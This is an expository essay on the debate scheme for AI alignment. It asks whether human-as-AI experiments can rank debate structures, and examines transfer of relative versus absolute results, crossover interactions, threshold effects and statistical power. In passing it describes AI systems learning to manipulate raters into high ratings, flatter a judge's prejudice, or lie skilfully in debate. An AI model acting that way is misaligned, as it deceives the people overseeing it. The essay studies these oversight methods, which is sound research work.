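# Whether experiments with people in the role of AI can rank alignment schemes for advanced AI

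## Debate and the use of people as stand-ins for AI systems

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. An alignment scheme is a method for doing this, usually by training a system on people's judgments of its work. Some schemes are meant for systems more capable than the people who oversee them, and nobody can test a scheme on systems that do not exist yet. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at the AI company OpenAI, suggested testing such schemes with people in the role of the AI systems. They hoped that these experiments could at least show which of two arrangements works better, even if the exact success rates did not carry over to advanced AI. They examined debate, a scheme in which two debaters argue for competing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner.

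### Why a person cannot check the work of a more capable system

Much of machine learning relies on people to supply the training signal, for example by labelling photographs or steering a robot arm for the system to imitate. When nobody can do a task, people may still be able to recognise when it is done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person who could not work out the joint movements can still tell a good backflip from a bad one.

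Some tasks are too large for one person to do, or to take in well enough to judge how well a machine is doing them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gives setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as examples. People could in principle wait and judge a system by its results, such as economic growth after several years, but the system would learn very slowly from that feedback. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell gave the example of an AI system running a large set of industrial robots, and said that she could not have told whether the robots were doing a good job overall. Judging is also harder when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and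 some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

A weak checker lets some errors through and also distorts what the system learns, because training rewards whatever the checker approves of. A system that learns from a person's ratings therefore also learns that person's blind spots. According to Christiano and colleagues, a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into high ratings. This can happen without any intent to deceive. As Irving and Askell point out, a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

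### How the debate game works

A person who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. But the objection may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. Irving and colleagues therefore have two AI systems make the objections and replies. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer before they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. If both could gain, they might collude on a consistent pair of lies. Developers would train the system by having it debate a copy of itself. This is called self-play, and AI systems have learned to play Go in the same way. After training, the system can give its opening answer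 without a debate.

Irving and Askell reuse an example from the 2018 paper, in which the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Red answers Alaska and Blue answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Red objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, so Bali wins. The debate stops when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge might have felt sure at each stage and been wrong. Red also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

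A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, temperatures, flights, jet lag and cost, with replies to every point. These possible exchanges form a tree, and the judge sees only one branch. That branch is evidence about the rest of the tree only if the debaters are skilled. Red wanted to win, so Red would have raised a stronger objection than the passport if there had been one.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2^100 whole numbers (more than 10^30) are prime. She must also state how many of those primes fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about one number. The judge checks some additions and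 tests whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues make the general point using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The judge can settle problems in the class P alone, and problems in NP if a single system can show it a solution x to check. With two debaters, Alice wins if there is a statement x such that, for every reply y by Bob, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and with a polynomial number of turns the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes perfect play and a limited judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues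 offer it as an analogy, and it does not predict how human judges would perform.

Whether debate works with human judges depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater playing to win does best by being honest, and the judge can reach correct answers well beyond their unaided ability. If it is false, the same training could produce a skilled liar. With a strongly prejudiced judge, for example, the best strategy might be to flatter the prejudice. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the judgment of people above some threshold and worsens the judgment of people below it. They call this only an intuition and do not claim to know on which side most people fall.

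Irving and colleagues ran one test with machines in every role. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. They then had two programs name different digits and take turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the dishonest program was counted as the winner if any of the nine false digits could fool the judge. Debate can therefore make a weak judge more accurate, but this test doesn't establish that it would help a human judge, because people have weaknesses that a digit classifier lacks.

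### People in the place of the debaters

Irving and Askell saw no reason to wait for better machines before studying whether people judge debates well enough, since that is a question about people. In the debate scheme, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In a human-as-AI experiment, two people replace the AI debaters, and the judge is still a person. No machine learning is involved, so a social scientist can run the entire experiment. The experiment tests whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

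The experimenters tell one debater to argue for the truth and the other to lie. They assign these roles because people often prefer to tell the truth, and two honest debaters would not test the judge. The scheme itself does not require an AI debater to lie, and both may even give the same answer. If the honest side beats any liar, a system trained to win should end up honest. This condition is hard to establish because unpractised liars may lose where practised ones would win. Irving and Askell therefore propose that debaters train against each other and that experimenters keep the ones who win more often. They concede that even then a better way of lying might remain undiscovered.

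The debaters must also have some advantage over the judge. Experimenters cannot recruit people with superhuman reasoning, so they give the debaters information that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This makes the experiment feasible but departs from the scheme, because a person who has read a hidden text still reasons much as the judge does.

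Irving and Askell call their design a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on how people use computers. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name around 1980, when he sat behind a curtain at Johns Hopkins University and played a calendar program that could understand typed English. There too, a person supplied an ability the software lacked so that researchers could study the person at the other end.

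In the debate experiments the judge knows that the debaters are people, whereas subjects in Wizard of Oz studies usually believe they are typing to a computer. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg explain in *Wizard of Oz Studies* that this belief matters because people adapt their language to whoever they think is listening. Their hidden operator, or wizard, worked from menus of ready-made text, since slow typing and spelling mistakes would have revealed that a person was replying. Kelley notes that some Wizard of Oz studies do tell the participant about the wizard. A judge who knows the debaters are human might trust or doubt them in ways that would not apply to an AI system. The debaters also have a harder job than the wizard, who has to seem more rigid than a person, because they have to argue as well as a system that might out-argue anyone.

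Irving and Askell turned to people because they judged that debate in natural language was well beyond the AI systems of 2019. Earlier work on debate and similar schemes had kept to toy tasks. When an audience member asked Askell in 2018 whether she was faking the AI, she agreed and explained that the necessary language models did not exist yet. In its announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI added that some faults in a scheme might appear only when people discuss complex questions of value, which the models of the day were too weak to do. Irving and Askell also expected findings about human judges to remain partly useful if other methods replaced debate: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." AI systems can now debate in prose, so human stand-ins may no longer be needed.

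### What makes a question suitable

An experiment of this kind is only as informative as the questions that the debaters argue about. Irving and Askell list nine requirements, of which these are the main ones:

- The experimenters know the true answer. In real use nobody would, but without it they could not tell whether the judge had chosen correctly.
- Some false answer is plausible. Otherwise the honest debater wins however poor the judge is.
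- The debaters know more than the judge. If they do not, one might as well ask the judge directly.
- The judge can check some of the facts. It is useless to debate the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see.

They add that a full proof of the answer should be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise the debaters would not need to respond to each other. The liar should not have tells, such as a tone of voice or a long pause before a lie, because an AI system would not have them. The experiment needs enough questions and participants for statistical analysis, and ideally the questions resemble those that people will one day ask advanced AI.

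Several of these requirements conflict. It is easier to find a plausible false answer to a hard question, but hard questions are less likely to have a known true answer. Realistic questions about ethics often have no agreed answer. Debaters who know much more than the judge are scarce and expensive, which makes it hard to gather enough data. Experts may also be bad at lying, since few outside law, politics and philosophy have practice in building a false but consistent case. This problem is the most worrying because it would make debate look better than it is. Irving and Askell suggest running many experiments that each meet some of the requirements, though they accept that this takes longer and could miss interactions between them.

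In one of their own prototypes, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog while the judge sees a blank screen. The debaters describe the picture and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal a single pixel, which is the only move that cannot be a lie. A liar who calls a floppy ear pointed has to explain what surrounds it, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute until one pixel settles it. The honest side won most of the informal games. The task meets all four of the main requirements, but the judge can spoil it by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar struggles with this but an AI liar might not, so it is hard to know how much the honest debaters' success means.

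Irving and Askell also had experts debate theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The debaters could quote only a small snippet of Wikipedia. In one debate the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater had little contact with the judge and never learned of the misunderstanding. For a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two informal debates on different questions cannot show that the judge's questions made the difference. Irving and Askell did conclude from them that the rules on turns, length, questions and quotation matter a great deal.

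### Other schemes

Researchers might also want to rank debate against other alignment schemes. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the current AI system, and the system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train each new system by rating its work. AI assistants trained in the same way help them by doing narrower tasks, such as summarising the plot of a novel the new system has written. People can take the AI parts in these schemes too. By 2019 the research organisation Ought was imitating amplification with teams of people who broke questions down and reassembled the answers.

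## Absolute and relative results, and the argument that relative ones carry over

An experiment with human debaters measures success rates for people, and advanced AI debaters might have quite different ones. Irving and Askell address this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, under the heading "Relative accuracy may be enough". Ideally, they write, researchers could show that a debate structure A is "truth-seeking with 90% confidence". They are not confident that such an absolute result would generalise to advanced AI, because it might hold for simple experimental tasks but fail later. They still hope for relative results, which would show that structure A is reliably better than structure B. Such a ranking, they write, "may be more likely to generalize into the future", and if it does, developers will know to use A.

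Irving and Askell say only that a ranking may generalise better than a success rate. Their advice to use A depends on the ranking holding, but they give no reason in that passage why it should, and later in the paper they call generalising from human debaters to future AI systems "a hard ask". The phrase "90% confidence" is also ambiguous. It could mean that judges reach the truth 90% of the time or that researchers are 90% sure the structure favours truth. The argument is much the same either way, but the first reading is easier to quantify.

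### What it means for a result to carry over

Let V(protocol, debaters, judge, questions) be the share of questions that the judge gets right. An all-human experiment measures V with people as the debaters, while developers want to know V with advanced AI systems as the debaters. If the judge and questions stay the same, we can write these as V(A, people) and V(A, AI), where A is the protocol, or set of debate rules.

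The absolute result for A transfers if V(A, AI) is close to V(A, people). The relative result transfers if V(A, AI) − V(B, AI) has the same sign as V(A, people) − V(B, people), meaning that the structure that did better with people also does better with AI. In practice the questions would also change, because the questions in an experiment must have known answers.

Neither an absolute result nor a relative one entails the other, so a relative claim isn't safer simply because it seems to claim less. Suppose that with human debaters, judges are right 90% of the time under A and 80% of the time under B. With AI debaters, A might stay at 90% while B rises to 95%, in which case the absolute result for A would carry over but the ranking would reverse. Alternatively, A might fall to 60% and B to 55%, in which case the ranking would carry over but the absolute result would not.

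The ranking follows if both absolute results transfer closely enough. If A leads by ten points, it stays ahead as long as each accuracy changes by less than five. So a relative claim is weaker than two absolute claims together, but not weaker than either alone.

When AI debaters replace human ones, the accuracy gap between debate structures A and B becomes the original gap plus the change in A's accuracy minus the change in B's. Relative results are attractive because any change the two structures share cancels out. The ranking reverses only if A's accuracy falls relative to B's by more than A's original lead. Whether that happens is an empirical question about how debates work.

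### The premises

The rest of the paper suggests that the argument relies on two points. Developers have to choose some debate structure anyway, so a ranking would help them even without success rates, and the judge is a person both in the experiment and in eventual use. The argument also requires that replacing the human debaters with AI would affect all structures in a similar way, though Irving and Askell never say so.

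Every debate needs a length and a speaking order, so developers who use debate for a given type of question have to choose a structure. But they can also decide not to use debate for that type of question. Irving and Askell call giving up "our most powerful intervention", by which they mean recognising that people cannot answer some types of question and preventing AI systems from pretending they can. They also think inaction is usually a safe fallback, since it matches what would happen without powerful AI. A ranking of debate structures does not help developers decide whether to use debate.

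Keeping a human judge in both settings does remove one source of error. If people tend to believe whoever spoke last, they will probably do so whether the speaker is a person or a machine, and a rule that corrects for this should help in both cases. But the same judge may respond differently to arguments that no human debater would have thought of. Irving and Askell leave open whether people who judge well in one domain also judge well in others. If not, they say, they would have little confidence that this ability transfers to the arguments of highly capable AI debaters. They also want to train judges, exclude those who give poor data and perhaps combine judges into teams, so a ranking measured with untrained individuals might not hold.

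The argument that relative results carry over depends mostly on the premise that all structures respond alike when AI replaces people. Suppose that when people debate, judges are right 80% of the time under structure A and 70% under structure B. If AI liars are more convincing whatever the rules, and accuracy falls by 15 points under each structure, the results become 65% and 55%. Both absolute results have changed, but A is still the better choice.

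The losses do not have to be equal. The order survives whenever a single rising curve turns each structure's old accuracy into its new one, even if some structures lose much more than others. Something close to this happened in image recognition, when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had used these two collections of labelled images for almost a decade to compare programs that name what a picture shows. Recht and colleagues drew new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the programs hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results well:

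new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On this line, a program that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a program that scored 70% would score 57.5%, so the gap between them would grow slightly. Some programs near the top changed places. The best on the old images came third on the new ones and the fourth came first, but their scores on the old images had differed by only 0.4 points.

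Small leads are also easily reversed in tests of language models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared model rankings on five full benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with rankings on selected questions from each. The overall rankings stayed much the same, but on four of the benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of the pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other swapped places.

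The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, draw a lesson from ImageNet that resembles Irving and Askell's hope. They argue that ImageNet scores do not reliably show how accurate a program will be on other images. They consider a claim about rankings "more modest and better supported", because programs that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other collections of images, including some that researchers had assembled quite differently. They infer that rankings will carry over from one test to others only when there is evidence of this kind.

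The comparison with debate is only partly encouraging. Recht and colleagues changed as little as they could and attribute the fall in accuracy to slightly harder images, which made the task harder for every program. Replacing people with advanced AI systems is a far larger change, and it might make lying easier under one set of rules than under another. Rankings of language models can shift a good deal when the task changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the tasks people might want to use them for.

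Unequal practice can also disturb a ranking. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared the rankings of language models on two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed at first and became much more alike after each model had trained on the task. Similarly, a debate structure could rank higher because the human debaters were already used to its rules. AI debaters would have trained under whichever rules the developers chose, so this advantage would disappear.

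### The sign and the size of an effect

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they ask whether an experiment in one place would turn out the same way elsewhere. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish effect-generalisation, which aims to carry over the size of an effect, from sign-generalisation, which aims to carry over only its direction. In one of their examples, an experiment in Miami, a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. Someone deciding whether to pay for such conversations across Florida needs to know how large the reduction would be, but the direction may be enough for testing a theory about how prejudice works.

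For debate, the treatment is using structure A instead of structure B, and its effect is V(A) − V(B). A relative result in Irving and Askell's sense concerns only the sign of this effect. Claiming that the sign carries over is weaker than claiming that the size does, because if the whole gap carries over, so does its direction. Egami and Hartman confirm that generalising the sign requires weaker assumptions, and they recommend it as a compromise when researchers cannot justify a claim about size.

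Inferring only the direction of an effect still requires what Egami and Hartman call the range assumption. It holds that the effect researchers cannot measure lies between the smallest and largest effects they have measured under several different conditions. If all the measured effects are positive, the unmeasured one must be positive too. Outside that range, researchers can only extrapolate. Egami and Hartman give the example of a study in Zimbabwe, which tested whether fear makes opponents of the government less willing to dissent. The study measured dissent through acts such as wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. The assumption would fail if the effect on much riskier acts were far smaller than any the study had measured.

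Human debate experiments could fail in the same way. Suppose that A beats B by 12 points with novice debaters, by 9 with students and by 6 with champions. A wins all three comparisons, but its lead shrinks as the debaters improve, and if that trend continued, B would eventually overtake it. The three wins would therefore be weaker support for A than they seem. The lead might instead level off at about 6 points, in which case A would still win with debaters far better than any person, but an experiment without such debaters cannot show this.

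The size of the difference also matters because better structures may need more human labor. Irving and Askell cannot rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, such as judging debates. If A needed twice as much of each judge's time as B, developers could not choose between them just by knowing that A is more accurate. They might do better to choose B and collect twice as many judgments.

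### Crossover interactions

Medical statisticians study a similar problem when a treatment works differently in different groups of patients. In a 1985 paper in *Biometrics*, Gail and Simon define a qualitative or crossover interaction as a case where one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for others. In a non-crossover interaction, the same treatment is better in every group, but by different amounts. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen. A large meta-analysis found that it helps patients with and without oestrogen receptors in their tumours, but helps those with the receptors more. A doctor who knew only that tamoxifen was better than no tamoxifen would make the right choice for both groups.

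If debate structures are like treatments and kinds of debater are like patient groups, a relative result fails to transfer exactly when there is a crossover interaction, meaning that one structure works better with human debaters and the other works better with AI debaters. Irving and Askell's argument therefore needs only the absence of such a crossover, not the stronger assumption that all structures respond alike to the change of debater.

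Direction also has the advantage of not depending on how researchers measure the effect. In the uniform drop from 80% and 70% to 65% and 55%, A stays ten points ahead of B. But judges under A go from making two-thirds as many errors as judges under B (20 against 30 per hundred questions) to making more than three-quarters as many (35 against 45). A's advantage is unchanged on the first measure and smaller on the second, but A is ahead on both.

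Crossovers do occur in tests of AI systems. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), seven of fifteen pairs of language models reversed order depending on the language of the test. Crossovers are also hard to detect. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, the usual tests for them are biased and not very powerful. A medical trial at least includes patients from each group, whereas an all-human debate experiment includes no AI debaters. Finding no crossover between weak and strong human debaters would give only limited reassurance about AI systems, which might also combine strengths and weaknesses in a way that no person does.

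### How a threshold could reverse a ranking

Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above a threshold of ability and harms those below it, which gives a reason to expect a crossover. They describe debate as an amplifier, and some structures may amplify more strongly than others. They do not mention this possibility in their paragraph on relative accuracy.

A simple formula shows what would follow. The formula and its numbers are illustrations and do not come from Irving and Askell. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Let a be the judge's ability, t the threshold and k the strength with which a structure amplifies:

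accuracy = 50 + k × (a − t)

Let k be 3 for structure A and 1 for structure B.

| Judge's ability relative to the threshold | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 above | 80% | 60% |
| 5 above | 65% | 55% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 5 below | 35% | 45% |
| 10 below | 20% | 40% |

The gap between the structures is 2 × (a − t), so it changes sign at the threshold. A higher threshold can therefore reverse the ranking even if the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose the judge's ability is 65 and the threshold is 60 when people debate. If AI debaters are better at making a false case sound right, the threshold might rise to 70. A would lead by 65% to 55% in the experiment but trail by 35% to 45% in use. Harder questions could have the same effect, since Irving and Askell allow that the threshold might vary widely between questions.

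In this model, a large lead does not prevent the ranking from reversing, because the structure that amplifies most helps most above the threshold and does the most harm below it. The ranking carries over only if judges stay above the threshold, meaning they are still right more than half the time when the debaters are AIs. That is an absolute claim, so the relative result depends on an absolute one, even though it was supposed to be useful when researchers could not rely on those.

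The model could be wrong in several ways. Irving and Askell note that the region between success and failure might be very wide. Better debaters might also lower the threshold, if skill helps the honest side more than the liar, and A's lead would then grow. The two structures might have different thresholds. If A's were 60 and B's were 70, A would stay ahead until the judge's ability fell to 55, where both structures would give 35%. The reversal would still happen, but only after A had begun to do harm.

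Voting shows the same pattern and does not need an invented value of k. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, by which majority votes can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones and make weakly bad judgments worse. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 64.8% when p is 0.6, which is better than a single judge, but only 35.2% when p is 0.4, which is worse. If each judge were right 60% of the time with human debaters but 40% of the time with AI debaters, an experiment with people would wrongly favour using three judges for AI debates. Judges who read the same debate would probably share some errors, so the real differences would be smaller in both cases.

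### Whether the best structure is good enough

A ranking can carry over perfectly and still leave developers with a bad method. In the lower half of the table, B beats A, but both do worse than a coin flip. A structure that finds the truth 62% of the time is better than one that finds it 58% of the time, but neither is fit for a decision where one error would be a catastrophe. Developers who are going to use some structure anyway should still use the better one, so the experiments have some value even when nobody trusts the success rates. But if developers could leave the question alone, they can't decide whether to do so from the ranking alone.

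They might try to cover that option by adding the unaided judge to the ranking as one more protocol. The comparison would still be relative, but it would lose the main advantage of relative results. A change of debaters cannot affect a judge who hears no debate, so there is no shared loss to cancel out. Suppose the unaided judge is right 68% of the time. In the uniform drop, A falls from 80% to 65% and B from 70% to 55%, so both start above the unaided judge and end below. A still ranks above B, but the judge now does better without either form of debate.

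Irving and Askell suggest that human experiments could narrow the range of designs, and that researchers could test the remaining ones once suitable AI systems exist. A ranking used this way can contain some errors as long as the best structure stays on the shortlist. In the threshold model, this approach could still go wrong if experimenters kept only the structures that amplify most, since all of them might fail together.

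They also expect negative results to be more believable than positive ones, because they think alignment gets harder as AI systems become more capable. If judges cannot resist human liars under some debate structure, they are unlikely to resist more skilled liars. "This structure fails" is an absolute result, and it may carry over more reliably than a relative one such as "A beats B". But it might not carry over either, because an honest AI debater might explain the truth well enough to win where an honest person lost.

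## How fine a ranking human experiments can deliver

The argument for relative results holds only if an experiment can show which structure is better. How hard that is depends on whether developers want to rule out a structure that does not work, learn whether one structure beats another, or rank several similar structures. Ten debates can be enough to rule out a bad structure, but ranking eight close variants can take tens of thousands of judgments.

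### The cost of comparing two structures

Suppose one group of judges hears debates under structure A and another hears debates under B, and each verdict is either right or wrong. If p and q are the true accuracies, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of verdicts n that each structure needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 84% from 74% takes about 256 verdicts per structure, while telling 84% from 81% takes about 2,500, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed.

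The figures of 84% and 74% come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The study collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, and the difference was significant (p = 0.04). By the formula, an experiment of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. The 95% interval around the gap runs from roughly 0 to 20 points, so the result supports the direction of the difference but gives little information about its size. Michael and colleagues also note that their sessions were not strictly independent, since they drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions.

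Their 19 participants completed 413 sessions, including some with AI debaters, between February and August 2023. At that pace, 2,500 debates under each of two structures would take more than six years.

Experimenters could save money by showing each debate to many judges, but people who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between two such verdicts is 0.3, using ten judges per transcript requires 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, times as many verdicts as using one. Using the same questions under both structures helps more, because a hard question then lowers both scores. The number of questions required is roughly 7.84 × d / (p − q)², where d is the share of questions that judges get right under one structure and wrong under the other. If d is 10%, about 870 questions are enough to tell 84% accuracy from 81%. But a different person has to judge each version, because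 nobody can judge the same question afresh twice, and differences between judges keep d from falling very low.

Other experiments with human judges have left gaps of a few points unresolved, even though AI debaters made the debates cheaper to produce. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges who began with sceptical views about COVID-19 ended at 69.0% accuracy after debate and 64.3% after consultancy. The 4.7-point difference was not significant (p = 0.2), and by the formula, detecting a gap of that size would take almost 1,600 judgments per protocol. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports identical accuracy whether judges questioned the debaters during the debate or only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to help judges resolve their uncertainty. The two formats may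 still differ in quality by an amount too small for that experiment to detect.

### The cost of ordering many

Eight structures make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and experimenters tested each pair at the 5% level, they would expect one or two false differences. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.12. Testing for a three-point gap near 84% then takes about 5,000 judgments per structure, or 40,000 in all. At ten minutes each, the judgments would take over 6,600 hours. Even so, each three-point gap would have at least a one-in-five chance of going undetected, so if the eight structures stood three points apart, one or two of the seven neighbouring pairs would probably remain unresolved.

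In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warn that statistical significance will be harder to reach because researchers may want to test many variations on debate and many ways of improving judges. They also expect that a new task may require new or retrained debaters. New debate rules could well require them too, in which case eight structures would need eight rounds of training.

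The largest recent comparison with human judges shows how coarse the results can be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about science and technology under five protocols, with AI systems as the debaters. They calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants to detect what statisticians call a medium effect, which is a gap of about 25 percentage points between two protocols when accuracy is near 50%. That is far larger than the gap one would expect from a change in speaking order.

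In two conditions of the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges read a debate and then answered either the question under debate or a related one. Accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the interval is also compatible with a loss or gain of more than ten points. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, gave the highest accuracy in the experiment (65.3%), followed by an unweighted vote (62.5%). Confirming that 2.8-point lead with independent samples would take more than 4,500 group decisions per method.

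### The cost of ruling a structure out

Showing that a structure fails can be much cheaper. Suppose somebody claims that judges are right 90% of the time under some structure, and they get four of the first ten debates wrong. If the claim were true and the debates independent, the probability of at least four errors would be

1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) ≈ 0.013,

where the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors. At 1.3%, four errors already count heavily against the claim.

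A test of ten debates can detect only serious failures, though. A structure with a true accuracy of 60% would produce four or more errors in about 62% of such tests, but one with a true accuracy of 80% would do so in only 12%. About 70 debates would give an 80% chance of showing that the second structure falls short of the claimed 90%. Comparing two structures with accuracies of 90% and 80% would take about 200 debates per structure, because experimenters would have to estimate two accuracies instead of testing one against a fixed number.

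Confirming that a structure meets the standard takes more trials than catching a bad failure. To be 95% confident that accuracy is above 90%, researchers would need 29 correct verdicts in a row. A structure with a true accuracy of 95% would produce such a run less than a quarter of the time. Researchers who test many structures may also reject a good one by chance. If they ran ten debates under each of eight structures that were all right 90% of the time, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one structure produced four or more errors.

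### A high standard or a margin over a baseline

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how their team at OpenAI replaced comparisons with a fixed standard in 2019. The team first planned to have debaters exchange short free-text statements and to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They would then have compared the workers' accuracy with two baselines: accuracy before seeing any arguments, and accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

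Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still did not work reliably after they switched to intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. They concluded that honesty needed a systematic advantage, and that a small lead over a baseline would not show that it had one. They set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts from judges who had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They say this was "much quicker to measure" than a statistical comparison, so they could revise the rules more often.

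The target also shaped how the team worked. The researchers tried to break any structure that seemed to succeed, using harder questions and more devious lies, and when one failed, they looked for the cause and designed a new rule to remove it. A dishonest strategy that reliably won on even one question would have counted as a negative result. This method finds faults efficiently, but debates chosen for their difficulty are not a random sample. Four errors in ten such debates show that a structure fails on hard cases, but not that its average accuracy is below 90%.

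The same question came up in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that proposed a new debate protocol to address obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. Irving wrote that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect this problem. Barnes replied that she favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply and "a high standard for efficacy" rather than a significant margin over a baseline. She argued that looking for small margins requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said that the high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of those that followed.

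Barnes's approach may suit this problem better than the larger experiments that Irving's complaint about statistical power might seem to call for. Suppose that an obfuscated argument changes the verdict in one debate out of twenty, lowering accuracy from 84% to 79%. An experiment that only counted verdicts would need more than 900 debates per structure to detect the drop. A skilled debater deliberately using such arguments might expose the weakness within a handful of debates, as long as the judges were attentive enough for their errors to be informative. Irving agrees with Barnes about how to design experiments, which is compatible with his earlier view that a ranking of structures would be useful.

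A fixed standard helps little in choosing between structures when none of them meets it. Structures that are 60% and 85% accurate both fail a 90% test, but anyone who had to use one would want the second. Researchers also need to know whether a new rule is an improvement, even if the structure still fails the test. Barnes and colleagues could judge this by checking whether a particular trick had stopped working. Improvement is harder to judge when it comes from many small causes and no single failure disappears.

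How demanding the standard is also depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the answer key that even ideal judges would score only about 92.5% on their reading questions, because some of the official answers were doubtful. A 90% target would therefore require near-perfect judging on those questions, but might require very little on easier ones. Doubtful answers matter less when comparing two schemes, since they usually lower both scores. Because the target is absolute, a failure to meet it is probably more likely to carry over to advanced AI than a success.

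### How the choice of measure affects the ranking

Two experimenters with the same data can rank protocols differently if they use different measures. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Judges who heard a single human consultant were right 74% of the time, much more often than if they had guessed. Yet their average score was −1.24, lower than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer a probability of one half at the start. Their score could be this low despite their accuracy because the formula subtracts points for long sessions and especially for confident errors.

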